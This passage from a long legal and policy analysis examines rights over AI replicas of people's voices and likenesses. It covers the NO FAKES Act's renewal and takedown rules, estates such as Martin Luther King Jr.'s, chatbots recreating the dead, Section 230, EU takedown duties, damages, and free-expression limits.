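| New York | 40 years | Performers and people with a commercially valuable identity who lived in the state | No |
| Tennessee | 10 years, then without limit | Everyone | Yes, after the first 10 years |
| NO FAKES Act | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | Everyone | Yes, for each renewal |
| Danish bill | 50 years | Everyone | No |
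| Germany | 10 years for the commercial side; longer, with no fixed end, against degradation | Everyone | No |
| China | While close relatives survive | Everyone | No |

### An actor who dies in 2030

Suppose that Congress passes the NO FAKES Act and that an actor dies on 1 March 2030. Her heirs receive the right whether or not she ever made money from her likeness, and the law works like this:

1. Until 1 March 2040, the heirs have the exclusive right to permit replicas of her. They need not use or register anything.
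2. To keep the right until 2045, they need "active and authorized public use" of her voice or likeness at some time between March 2038 and March 2040. In the same two years they must file a notice with the Copyright Office, stating under penalty of perjury that the use took place.
3. They must repeat this in the last two years of every five-year period.
4. Twelve renewals would take them to 1 March 2100, when the right ends whatever they do.

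The condition about use resembles Tennessee's, and it would have had an awkward result in the version that senators introduced in May. A family that kept a dead parent out of public view would have had no use to show the Copyright Office in 2040, so it would have lost the right, and anyone could then have published replicas. To renew the right and go on refusing replicas, the family would have had to license something else, such as a photograph for mugs, because the text required a use but did not say that it had to be a replica.

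The U.S. Senate committee's substitute mostly solves this for performers. Heirs can renew if a sound recording or audiovisual work in which people can readily identify the performer is commercially available. The actor's heirs can turn down every proposed replica and still renew in 2040, as long as someone is selling or streaming her old films.

The heirs' notice must declare that they themselves have "engaged in" the public use, but the studio may be the one selling the films. A court would probably read the two clauses together. Congress should still fix the wording, because people must sign the notice under penalty of perjury.

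The rewrite does not help the retired nurse. If she also dies in March 2030, her children inherit the same right as the actor's, but she made no films or records. Unless they put her voice or face to public commercial use, they lose the right in 2040 and her neighbour can publish his poem. They might keep the right by offering a recording of her for sale at a dollar, because the bill sets no minimum price or number of buyers. This is a strange requirement for a family that only wants to stop others from using her voice or face.

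Requiring use as a condition of renewal is sensible because it clears away rights that nobody cares about, so a film-maker in 2060 need not trace a dead woman's great-grandchildren. But a filing requirement would do the same without requiring use. The heirs could renew the right by telling the Copyright Office that they still want it and don't allow replicas. A film-maker would then know whom to ask and what answer to expect.

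The bill's ban on assignment and its ten-year limit on licences also end when the person dies. A company could therefore buy a dead actor's replica rights from her heirs and own them until 2100, although it could not have owned them while she was alive.

The U.S. Senate print contains a rule, absent from the May version, for people who died at least ten years before the law's enactment. Their heirs would have 90 days from the law's effective date to register, and would have to show authorised public use in the two years before enactment. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, so families would have about nine months between enactment and the deadline. A family that missed the deadline because it didn't know about it would get no federal right. Martin Luther King Jr.'s heirs could presumably qualify, but their federal right would end in April 2038, 70 years after his death.

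State law could still protect some families after the federal right lapses. According to the law blog Byte Back, the bill would leave in place state laws on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025. California's replica rule took effect on 1 January, so if a Californian star's family let the federal right lapse in 2040, they could still rely on state protection, which lasts 70 years after death. New York amended its law in December 2025, too late for the exemption, so the bill might override that amendment for films and other expressive works.

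### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

When OpenAI launched its Sora app in autumn 2025, living people could decide who used their likeness, but anyone could make videos of "historical figures". Users soon made clips of Martin Luther King Jr., including one in which he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop sending her such videos. Zelda Williams had made the same request about her father, the comedian Robin Williams, a few days earlier.

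On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of King at the estate's request. OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Estates and other authorised representatives could now ask OpenAI to block depictions of a person.

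No court ruled on the dispute, and the estate's legal position was uncertain. Georgia's highest court decided in 1982, in a case against a company selling plastic busts of King, that his publicity right passed to his heirs. That decision helps the estate against sellers of merchandise, but a user who posts a tasteless video for free is not obviously selling anything. OpenAI could also have argued that the user, not the company, chose what King did in the video.

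Bernice King objected to strangers degrading her father, not to lost licence fees. Her concern was close to that of the German judges in *Mephisto*. But the estate that reached an agreement with OpenAI had an established property right and an experienced licensing business. The new policy covered public figures, so the family of a private person, such as a nurse, would have had to rely on the app's ordinary complaints process.

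The original exception seems hard to defend on grounds of either dignity or property. A dead politician had no protection even from clips with no historical or political point, although a living one could keep himself out of Sora altogether. A total block on King goes too far the other way, since it also stops a teacher from carefully reconstructing a speech that nobody filmed. OpenAI described its block as a pause while it improved its safeguards, but it closed the app in April 2026.

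### Chatbots that speak for the dead

Independent developers, as well as film studios and pranksters, recreate the dead. In *His Name, Their Judgment*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) studied what happened after the death on 24 March 2026 of Zhang Xuefeng, who was famous for advising Chinese families on university admissions. Within weeks, independent developers had used his books, interviews and speeches to write instructions that made a chatbot give advice in his manner. Some people also fine-tuned models on transcripts of his broadcasts.

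Shi and DiFranzo ran six searches on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and recorded the first 100 results of each. After removing duplicates and irrelevant posts, they had 115 posts directly about AI versions of Zhang, and 917 comments on those posts that contained text. A native Chinese speaker read them all and grouped the arguments by theme. This method can identify what people argued about on one platform, where search results vary by user, but not how many people held each view.

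Some commenters defended the chatbots as free help for families who could not afford an adviser. Packages linked to Zhang's own service had cost 11,999 or 17,999 yuan in 2024. One commenter argued that opposing Zhang's re-creation meant opposing poorer families, and another asked how a chatbot differed from a person who studies his books and advises others. Opponents asked whether Zhang's family or company had agreed to the chatbots, and whether income from a chatbot built from his ability should go to his descendants. Others feared that the chatbot would say things he never would have said, or disliked the idea of making a dead man keep working.

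The argument about his books holds when the chatbot only repeats Zhang's ideas about choosing a degree, because nobody owns those ideas. It fails once the chatbot gives new advice in his name. Admissions rules change every year, and one commenter expected his knowledge to be obsolete within one or two years. A developer proposed to keep the model current by collecting other people's experiences, rewriting them in Zhang's style and training on them. Families would then be trusting strangers' advice because of Zhang's reputation.

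A right in voice and likeness might not cover a chatbot that only writes text, however well it imitated Zhang. The NO FAKES Act would not, because it deals with realistic copies of a voice or a visual likeness. Chinese law is broader because Article 994 also protects a dead person's name. The Supreme People's Court's guidance of September 2026 expressly addresses AI uses that infringe the interests of the dead, and what service providers must do after a complaint.

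For *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo read companies' public pages for 93 products, mostly on English-language websites. Fifty-three products recreate or commemorate dead people, 17 do the same for pets, and 23 are general tools for copying a voice or personality. For each product, they checked whether an outsider could find out who may authorise a recreation, how to object to it and how to delete or export it.

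Most of the pages explained little beyond how to get started. Of the 53 products for dead people, 51 had little information about consent or authority, 49 about objections, and 45 about deletion or export. Of all 93 products, only 14 emphasised recordings that people had made of themselves while alive, and 53 took the uploader's word. One researcher did most of the coding, and nobody opened an account or tested a complaint, so some companies may have better procedures than their websites suggest. But a brother who objects to a chatbot of his sister usually has no account and can consult only the public pages.

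The same paper describes two recreations of dead people who had not given permission. Joshua Barbeau used old messages from his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, to set up a chatbot that wrote new ones in her style. In March 2024, strangers in China circulated a video in which the dead singer and actor Qiao Renliang greeted his fans. Qiao's father said nobody had consulted the family and asked for the video to be removed. Barbeau knew Pereira well and kept control of the conversation, whereas the strangers used Qiao's likeness to draw an audience. A law that treated the two cases alike would be too hard on Barbeau. The NO FAKES Act would not apply to him because it covers only replicas made available to the public.

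### Heirs who sell, and heirs who have to

The usual objection to inheritable rights is that heirs may exploit the dead. During the 2018 Super Bowl, an advertisement for Ram trucks used a recording of a sermon by Martin Luther King Jr. Elsewhere in the same sermon, he had warned his congregation about advertisers who persuade people to buy cars they can't afford. The estate's licensing company had approved the advertisement, but the King Center, which Bernice King runs, said that the Center had not. With an AI replica of King's voice, the estate could have made an advertisement in which he appeared to recommend the truck.

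Heirs may also have barely known the person. Monroe left most of her estate to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg. His share passed to his widow, whom he had married after Monroe's death, and a brand-management company later bought the rights. Such transfers are normal for property, but they are a poor way to choose who judges what Monroe would have wanted.

Germany requires heirs to follow the dead person's presumed wishes. This is a good rule where the wishes are clear, and it would have given King's admirers something to cite against the truck advertisement. However, it is generally the heirs who can enforce the rule, and they won't challenge a licence they granted themselves. A workable version would let another close relative, or a person named in the will, challenge it.

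A related objection is that inheritance tax can push unwilling heirs into licensing a likeness to pay it. American estate tax is based on what a buyer would pay for the likeness. Michael Jackson's estate valued his name and likeness at $2,105, while the Internal Revenue Service first valued them at $434 million and later argued for $161 million. In 2021 a judge set the value at about $4.15 million, partly because scandal had damaged Jackson's reputation before he died.

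The federal estate tax is 40% of an estate's value above $15 million. If an actor leaves a house and savings worth $14 million, and the authorities value her replica rights at $6 million, her heirs owe $2 million, all of it because of rights they may never intend to use. They could pay the tax from the savings, so it doesn't force them to license her replica. But if most of the $14 million is the house, a film studio's offer for the replica rights will look attractive. The problem is limited to the very few families this rich. Congress could deal with it by taxing licence income when it arrives instead of the value of unused rights.

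Long terms also make it harder to depict the past. A historian or film-maker in 2095 would need permission for some replicas of a person who died in 2030, from heirs who had probably never met her. If she and each of her descendants had three children, she would have 27 great-grandchildren. California lets whoever holds more than half of the rights decide, but the NO FAKES Act has no rule for heirs who disagree. The Act's exceptions for biography and satire would protect many films, though a cautious producer may pay for permission anyway.

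An estate can use copyright to control historical material. Ava DuVernay had to write new speeches for King in her film *Selma* because his estate had licensed the film rights to the originals to another studio. Rights based on dignity can restrict art too. Although no heir was asking for a fee, a ban kept *Mephisto*, a serious novel about Nazi Germany, out of West German bookshops for years. For historians, the length of the right and the breadth of its exceptions matter most. Seventy years seems too long whether the right is based on dignity or property, because by 2100 hardly anyone will remember the actor, and income so far off will have made no difference to her career.

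### A wish recorded in life

People could settle many of these questions themselves before they die. Robin Williams left the rights to his name and likeness to a charitable foundation and barred their commercial use for 25 years after his death in 2014. The gift to charity also reduced the risk of a large tax bill. Since 2016, French law has let people leave instructions about their personal data and name someone to carry them out. People could leave similar instructions about AI replicas, stating whether they want any, for what purposes, and until when.

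This suits the dignity account better than inheritance does, because the decision stays with the person whose voice it is. Relatives also would not have to guess what the person wanted. But a simple yes does not specify what the person agreed to. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish between agreeing to be recreated, agreeing to a particular task and agreeing to serve indefinitely.

Michael Bommer, a German with terminal cancer, made his wishes clearer than most people do. He worked with a company called Eternos to build an AI version of himself that could answer his family's questions, and recorded 300 phrases so that it could speak in his voice. A newspaper reported that it would belong to his wife, who could delete it. The AI version still depended on Eternos, which might change its models or close. His wife was not sure she would use it, and no one should be obliged to listen to a recreation because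 the person wanted to be recreated.

The NO FAKES Act would protect recorded wishes unevenly. A person could leave the right over her voice and likeness to a trust with instructions to refuse all replicas. If she died in 2030, the trustees could enforce her refusal until 2040, but they could renew the right after that only if her voice or likeness was being used publicly. An actor's refusal could last until 2100 because her films would count as public use. The nurse's refusal would expire after ten years unless her trustees found a recording or image of her to sell.

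Many people die without even making a will, so most will not record a wish about replicas, and the law needs a default. It could reasonably forbid new public replicas for a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless the person or her closest relatives agreed to them. An express refusal could last longer, with no requirement that her voice or likeness be in use. Twenty years is a guess, but it would cover the time when her children are most likely to come across a clone of her voice.

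## Removing unauthorised copies and protecting free expression

A schoolteacher whose pupil has cloned her voice probably wants the recording taken off the internet before she thinks about damages. Suing the pupil may not achieve that, because he may have posted it anonymously and strangers may have copied it since. The platform that hosts the recording can delete it in minutes. In the United States, whether the platform has a legal reason to delete it depends partly on whether her right over her voice counts as property.

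### Section 230 and its exception

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If the teacher sued the platform for defamation or emotional distress, a judge would dismiss the claim even if the platform had ignored her complaints for a year. Section 230 makes an exception for laws "pertaining to intellectual property" but doesn't define the phrase, and federal courts disagree about whether it includes a state's right of publicity.

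In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of erotic photographs sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites that had copied its pictures. Its claims relied partly on publicity rights that its models had assigned to it. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the intellectual property exception to Section 230 immunity covers only federal law. State laws vary widely, and the judges thought platforms would lose much of their protection if any state could create its own exception. Publicity rights exist only in state law, so platforms in that region are immune from claims based on them.

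The appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a television presenter, discovered that a Facebook advertisement for a dating app included a photograph of her from a shop's security camera. By two votes to one, the court held that state intellectual property laws count too, and that Pennsylvania's publicity law is one of them because it protects the commercial value of a person's identity. The majority did not decide whether other states' publicity laws qualify.

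An earlier New Hampshire case, *Doe v. Friendfinder Network* (2008), shows how treating a right as property can help someone who isn't famous. An anonymous user of a sex-dating site had created a profile that seemed to describe the claimant. The judge dismissed her claims for intrusion and for presenting her in a false light because Section 230 blocked them, but he let her claim for appropriating her identity continue because he regarded it as protecting property. The dismissed claims addressed the humiliation, which presumably upset her more than any loss of market value.

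States cannot easily order platforms to remove deepfakes. In August 2025, a federal judge held that Section 230 barred a California law requiring platforms to remove certain election deepfakes. One of the challengers, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody campaign advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice.

Congress can write another exception to Section 230, as it did in 2018 for some claims about sex trafficking. The committee's version of the NO FAKES Act, in the U.S. Senate print, keeps the clause that classes the new right as intellectual property, which would settle the dispute between the two appeals courts for the federal right. But Congress could get the same result by stating that Section 230 does not apply, without classing voices as property. The label matters much more when a judge applies an existing state law, because judges cannot add exceptions.

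### Goodyear's argument for the label

Some scholars want judges to use the label deliberately. Goodyear, in *Dignity and Deepfakes*, argues for this in roughly five steps:

1. Deepfakes harm people through copying and distribution together, as portable cameras and the popular press did in the 1890s, so a good remedy has to reach platforms.
2. Defamation, emotional distress and state laws on intimate images fit the injury, but Section 230 largely stops people from using them against platforms.
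3. Copyright and trademark claims get past Section 230 but have little to do with dignity.
4. The right of publicity has features of both privacy and intellectual property. If courts class it as intellectual property, platforms that learn of an unauthorised likeness and leave it up will risk liability, so they will adopt notice and takedown.
5. Courts should also return to the right's original purpose and stop limiting it to commercial uses, so that it covers sexual and humiliating deepfakes.

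The proposal needs no new legislation, which is an advantage given how long Congress has taken. In *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, Inserra (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises the federal bill for using the label in much the same way. Section 230 was designed to remove the incentive to delete lawful speech, and Inserra thinks this use of the label would restore it.

The fourth and fifth steps are also in tension. The *Hepp* court classed Pennsylvania's law as intellectual property because it protects commercial value. If courts drop the commercial element so that the teacher can sue, her claim will look more like the privacy claims that the New Hampshire judge dismissed. Goodyear acknowledges that the solution depends on several contested points. The solution would also fail in California unless the Ninth Circuit reversed its position or the Supreme Court overruled it.

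### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Under EU law, a platform has the same duties whether rights over a likeness or voice are based on dignity or property. The Digital Services Act (DSA) defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or a member state's law, whatever that law is about. A hosting company is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it knows. A complaint gives it that knowledge if it would let a careful company see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination.

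A Danish personality right would therefore work as well as a copyright for this purpose. The Danish bill would mainly make complaints easier to judge. People in Denmark now rely partly on unwritten rules about personality, which a moderator in another country may not know. Under section 73a, the moderator would ask whether the video realistically imitates the person complaining and whether that person agreed to it. Putting the rule in the Copyright Act may also help a little, because platforms already have staff and forms for copyright complaints.

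The DSA also gives the person who posted the video some protection. The platform must tell them why it removed it. Larger platforms must let them appeal for free, and must suspend people who frequently send clearly unfounded complaints. Regulators can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, but mainly for failing to run the system properly, so an honest mistake about one parody is much less risky for the platform.

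A right based on privacy can impose an even heavier duty on platforms, without the person needing a property right. In December 2025, the EU's highest court decided *Russmedia*, a case about an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. The court held that the operator was responsible under the GDPR and could not rely on the usual protection for hosts. The operator should have checked before publication whether an advertisement containing such sensitive information came from the woman herself.

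### How a complaint would work under the NO FAKES Act

Suppose the NO FAKES Act is in force and the teacher finds the pupil's recording on a large video site. Under the committee's text, the procedure would be:

1. She sends a signed notice to the site's registered agent. It identifies her and the recording, and states that she believes in good faith that the replica is unauthorised and that none of the speech exceptions applies.
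2. The site removes the recording as soon as is "technologically and practically feasible". There is no deadline in hours.
3. The site also removes matching copies that people upload after it has processed her notice. It finds them with a *digital fingerprint*, a code that identifies one particular piece of material.
4. It tells both her and the pupil what it has done.
5. The pupil may send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that the recording is not a replica, that its use was authorised, or that an exception or other defence applies. He must sign it by hand in front of a notary, give his address and accept the authority of a federal court.
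6. The site may then restore the recording, but not until at least 14 days after it receives the counter-notice. If the teacher sues, the recording has to come down again.

A site that follows the procedure owes her nothing. If it ignores her notice but has made a good-faith effort to meet its obligations under the Act, it owes at least $25,000 per work. If it has made no such effort, it owes $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per work.

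The 2026 bill adds a counter-notice procedure for the person who posted the material, which earlier versions lacked, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. It is modelled on the procedure for copyright complaints in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, but the DMCA is easier on the person who posted. It accepts an electronic signature, and a platform that wants protection from that person's claims must generally restore the material within 14 business days unless the complainant sues. The NO FAKES Act makes restoring it optional. If a comedian posts a sketch in a senator's cloned voice ten days before an election and the site removes it, the sketch cannot return under the NO FAKES procedure before the vote.

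The bill's matching duty covers only later uploads that match the fingerprint of a replica someone has already reported, and the fingerprint must be precise enough to make a false match practically impossible. Platforms otherwise have no duty to monitor what users post. Critics have overstated this duty. *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says platforms would essentially have to filter for anything that might be a digital replica.

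That precision limits how much matching can help the teacher. If the site uses a cryptographic hash, which the bill allows, a pupil can change the file's fingerprint by trimming half a second from the recording, and the teacher then has to send another notice. Software that tolerates small changes would catch more copies, but the site could use it only if the software was still almost certain not to confuse two different recordings. Fingerprints also don't capture context, so the same file would match even if a fact-checker uploaded it with a caption explaining that it is fake.

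### Removing intimate images within 48 hours

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate deepfakes quickly without giving anyone a property right in their likeness. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, subject to some conditions, and covers realistic AI fakes as well as real pictures. A platform that receives a valid request has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty and can seek civil penalties, but victims cannot sue the platform under the Act.

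Representative Madeleine Dean described the purpose of the TAKE IT DOWN Act as protecting Americans' "privacy and dignity", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*. One of the act's sponsors, Ted Cruz, blocked the NO FAKES Act in September. During that dispute, he cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only major AI bill to have become law in the current Congress, Raw Story reports.

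| | NO FAKES Act | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Danish bill and the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can report | Realistic replicas of a voice or likeness | Intimate images, real or fake | Realistic imitations of a voice or appearance |
| Deadline for removal | As soon as feasible | 48 hours | Quickly, with no fixed number of hours |
| Further copies | Later uploads with the same fingerprint | Known identical copies | No general duty to search |
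| How the poster can object | Notarised counter-notice | No procedure in the Act | Appeal within larger platforms, then an outside body or a court |
| Main pressure on the platform | Lawsuits, with fixed damages | Penalties from the Federal Trade Commission | Liability once it knows, and regulators' fines |

The 48-hour rule has applied since 19 May 2026. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they meet on time or how many lawful pictures they remove, so it is hard to tell how well the rule has worked. EFF thinks the system threatens free expression, privacy and due process without doing much about the problem. It says 48 states already have laws against distributing intimate images without consent, and wants Congress to build on those. Goodyear objects that the removal procedure has no First Amendment exceptions.

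Platforms have little reason to refuse a removal request. They risk a penalty if they leave up an image they should have removed, while the Act protects them if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Someone could abuse this by reporting an adult performer's legitimate work. The harm to public debate is probably small, though, because people rarely need to publish a stranger's intimate image to make a political point. It would no longer be small if Congress extended the procedure to all deepfakes, many of which depict politicians.

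The Act does not help the teacher, because the pupil's recording is not an intimate image. But it shows that Congress can protect people's dignity by giving platforms a firm deadline for removing content, without deciding who owns a person's likeness.

### What a film star and a teacher could recover

Removing a copy doesn't make up for the harm already done, so the way courts measure damages matters a great deal. Suppose a company uses a clone of a woman's voice in one online advertisement without her permission. A film star would have charged $500,000 for that use, while an unknown teacher might have accepted $500. Suppose also that a jury would value either woman's distress at $20,000.

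| Measure of damages | Film star | Unknown teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Notional licence fee | $500,000 | $500 |
| Fixed sum from a company under the NO FAKES Act | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Compensation for injury to feelings | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The notional fee gives the star a thousand times as much as the teacher for the same act. The fee would hardly deter a company from using the teacher's voice, since the company would pay only what it should have paid anyway, and only if she caught it. The fixed sum works much better for her. The NO FAKES Act awards either the fixed sum or the claimant's actual damages plus the company's profits, whichever is larger, so the star could still claim her $500,000.

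A licence fee makes even less sense for the pupil's recording, because there is no market for a teacher's voice insulting her colleagues. The fixed sum would be $5,000, because the pupil is an individual. The teacher might deserve much more for her distress if parents believed the recording and she had to leave the school. A court could also put a higher value on her distress than on a star's, since a star can reach millions of people with a denial.

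It is unclear whether the Act would allow damages for distress, because it does not define "actual damages" and American courts have read that phrase differently in different statutes. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), a pilot sued under the federal Privacy Act after one government agency told another that he had HIV. The Supreme Court held that "actual damages" in that law meant financial loss, partly because courts read waivers of the government's immunity narrowly. A company could not rely on government immunity, but it could argue that damages for taking property are financial too. The property label could therefore cost the teacher money, and Congress could prevent this by adding the words "including emotional distress".

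Fixed sums can also be too high. Under the NO FAKES Act, someone who posts twenty harmless songs in his neighbour's cloned voice would owe $100,000 if he knew that she had not agreed, even if he labelled every song as AI-generated. The Act does not let courts choose from a range, whereas American copyright law usually lets them award between $750 and $30,000 per work.

The rule on lawyers' fees may matter as much to the teacher as the award. Few lawyers would spend $40,000 worth of time on a claim for $5,000. Under the Act, a losing defendant must pay the claimant's reasonable fees, which makes such cases possible if the defendant has money. A defendant who wins recovers fees only if the claimant sued in bad faith. A parodist with a good defence may therefore settle because winning in court would cost more.

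### Publicity rights and the First Amendment

The Supreme Court has decided only one case about the right of publicity. In 1972, a television station filmed the whole of Hugo Zacchini's human cannonball act, about 15 seconds long, at an Ohio fair after he asked its reporter not to. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977), the court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not protect the station from having to pay him. The majority compared his right to copyright and worried that people would not buy tickets for an act they could watch free on the news. Goodyear sees the decision as an important reason American lawyers came to treat publicity as an economic right and lost sight of dignity.

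Claims based on hurt feelings have done worse against the First Amendment. *Hustler* magazine published a fake advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. A jury awarded him damages for emotional distress, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award in 1988. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for such a parody without proving that it contains a false statement of fact made knowingly or recklessly. The jury had found that nobody would take the advertisement as fact. A realistic clone may not get the same protection, because people can believe it is real.

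In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), California's Supreme Court devised the *transformative-use test* for creative works that use a celebrity's likeness. An artist had sold T-shirts printed with his realistic charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether the likeness was just raw material for something new or was "the very sum and substance" of the work. The artist lost because he had drawn the comedians skilfully but literally. Two years later, the court applied the test to a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains, and the publisher won.

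AI replicas are realistic by design, so a court that looks only at the likeness will nearly always find it untransformed. A California appeals court decided a similar case in 2011. The band No Doubt had let a company put realistic avatars of its members in the video game *Band Hero*, but players could make the avatars perform songs the band hadn't approved. The court held that the company had no First Amendment defence, because the avatars were exact depictions of the musicians doing what made them famous.

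Judges disagree about whether to consider only the likeness or the whole work. In a 2013 case about college football players in a video game, two federal judges focused on each player's avatar, while a dissenting judge would have considered the creative content of the entire game. The choice matters for political deepfakes, because a song in which a senator's cloned voice apologises for her voting record is clearly a new work even though it copies her voice exactly.

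However, looking at the whole work can protect too much. If a publisher uses a clone of a narrator's voice to read a new novel, the novel is original, but the clone replaces her work. A court could deal with both this case and the senator's by also asking whether the copy replaces the person's own performance, which was the main concern in *Zacchini*. The senator's singing apology doesn't, because the senator doesn't make a living that way. This question works well for performers, but it is little help to the teacher, whose complaint is that people may believe she said those things.

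### Weighing privacy against expression in Europe

European courts start by giving equal rank to the right to private life, protected by Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the right to freedom of expression, protected by Article 10. In *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights considered a magazine's photograph of Princess Caroline of Monaco on a skiing holiday. The judges asked whether the publication contributed to a debate of general interest, how well known she was, how she had behaved towards the press, what the publication contained and how the photographer had taken the picture. They upheld a German decision allowing the photograph because it accompanied an article about how the family was behaving while her father, the reigning prince, was ill.

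This approach works for people who are not famous. The teacher's obscurity helps her case because a fake recording of her adds little to public debate. An American court applying the transformative-use test, by contrast, would be using a rule made for celebrities. The drawback of weighing several factors is that someone making a satirical video cannot easily predict what a judge will decide.

In 2005, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on a manipulated photograph from a business magazine. It showed Ron Sommer, who was head of Deutsche Telekom when it was published, sitting on a crumbling letter T, the company's logo. Readers could see that the scene was satire, but the magazine had put a slightly stretched image of Sommer's head on another man's body, which made his face look fuller. The court held that the satirical message did not justify a change to his features that readers would not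 notice, because people assume that a photograph shows what someone looks like.

Applied to AI, this reasoning would let a satirist place a politician in an absurd scene but not secretly alter how he looks or sounds. Its weakness is that satire could be restricted for everyone because some viewers would miss the joke. Clear labelling would solve most of that problem in Germany, but it would not help much under the NO FAKES Act, because stating that a replica is unauthorised or AI-generated is not a defence.

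### The exceptions in the two bills

The NO FAKES Act has a list of exceptions, mainly for:

- news, public affairs and sports programmes in which the replica is relevant to the subject;
- documentaries and historical or biographical works, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part;
- "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", if the use is consistent with the public interest;
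- fleeting or negligible uses.

The exceptions don't apply to sexually explicit replicas. Inserra objects that the list of exceptions is closed, so it might leave out other speech that the Constitution protects. Inserra also objects that the First Amendment does not require speech to be "bona fide" or to serve the public interest. The second objection seems right. A judge would have to decide whether a rude joke about a president served the public interest, and people's answers would probably depend on their politics.

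Politicians are already interested in using the bill this way. Inserra reports that Senator Peter Welch, one of its sponsors, told the committee the bill was needed because of an AI advertisement attacking Becca Balint, a member of Congress from his state. Welch said the advertisement "was not satire". Even if he was right, it could still have been criticism, which is also on the list.

Another advertisement shows how hard these cases can be. In October 2025, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released an AI video of the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, appearing to say "every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. He had said those words to a news outlet, but not on camera, so viewers were also judging a tone and a smile that software had produced. The video carried a small AI label. Under the NO FAKES Act, the Republicans would argue that the video was criticism,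 and Schumer would argue that a fake recording was not bona fide criticism.

Under the Danish bill, such a video would probably count as political criticism. The bill's limit for dangerous misinformation is better than a public-interest test because it depends on harm. A video of a fake health minister telling diabetics to stop taking insulin would lose the exception, while one of a fake finance minister singing about taxes would keep it. Election material is less clear. A fake party leader announcing the wrong polling day could stop people from voting, but judges may disagree about whether that endangers anyone in the bill's sense. The limit also protects the public more than the person imitated, so a cruel fake that endangers nobody could still qualify as satire.

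Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the American committee also protected speech with an amendment limiting liability when a deepfake happens to resemble someone who isn't famous. A film-maker who generates a face for a fictional murderer would not be liable to a stranger who looks like the character by coincidence, provided the stranger has no public recognition or his likeness has no commercial value. The limit would not apply to a film star with the same face, although she would still have to prove that the film-maker knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. The rule is sensible for the stranger, since a generated face will often look like somebody, but it makes a right that is supposed to belong equally to everyone depend partly on fame.

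### The objections to the NO FAKES Act and the sponsors' reply

The main dispute is about what platforms would do before any court considered these exceptions. EFF signed a letter opposing the bill with groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They argue that anyone who dislikes a lawful video could get it removed by complaining, because platforms would delete it before checking whether the complaint was valid.

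The bill can give sites a financial incentive to delete material that is probably lawful. Suppose a site is 95% sure that a sketch is lawful satire. If it leaves the sketch up, it has a 5% chance of owing $25,000, an expected cost of $1,250 before legal fees. If the sketch earns $50 in advertising, deleting it clearly makes financial sense. Even at 99% certainty, the expected cost is $250. The bill limits liability to actual damages for a site that reasonably believed the material was not a replica, but not for one that reasonably believed a replica was satire or news.

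EFF says a platform that guesses wrong faces penalties of up to $750,000 per work. That maximum applies only to platforms that have not made a good-faith effort to comply, though a complainant might argue that refusing a valid notice shows a lack of good faith. Inserra cites an industry estimate that about 1,300 uploads could cost a platform more than $1 billion. At the good-faith rate, the same uploads would cost $32.5 million, which still gives the platform a strong reason to delete them.

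Experience with copyright complaints also supports the critics, though less precisely. Inserra cites studies in which between 5% and 70% of complaints were false or improper, a range so wide that the studies almost certainly measured different things. He also cites Google's own data, which show that about half of the requests it receives under Europe's "right to be forgotten" are improper. That example partly weakens his case, since Google evidently reviews these requests and refuses many of them. Platforms can resist bad complaints when they risk little by refusing in good faith.

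The bill makes anyone who knowingly sends a false notice liable for at least $25,000 in damages, and it treats failing to consider the exceptions in good faith as a knowing falsehood. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) criticised the previous version for not requiring notices to be objectively reasonable, and the new text doesn't require it either. A politician who sincerely but unreasonably believes that no joke about him is satire can therefore keep sending notices without owing these damages.

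A complainant could also find out who posted the material by giving a court clerk the notice and a sworn statement. The clerk would order the platform to identify the person, without a judge first considering whether the complaint had merit. This would help the teacher identify an anonymous pupil, but it could also help an employer identify an anonymous critic.

The critics also object to making this a property right. Trendacosta would prefer a privacy right, because studios and record labels are likely to make artists sign a property right away. The bill partly addresses this by banning assignment during the artist's life and limiting licences to ten years, but it also lets a record company with an exclusive contract send notices and sue over replicas of its artist. A label could therefore take down fans' AI covers that the singer herself enjoys, unless she had validly authorised them.

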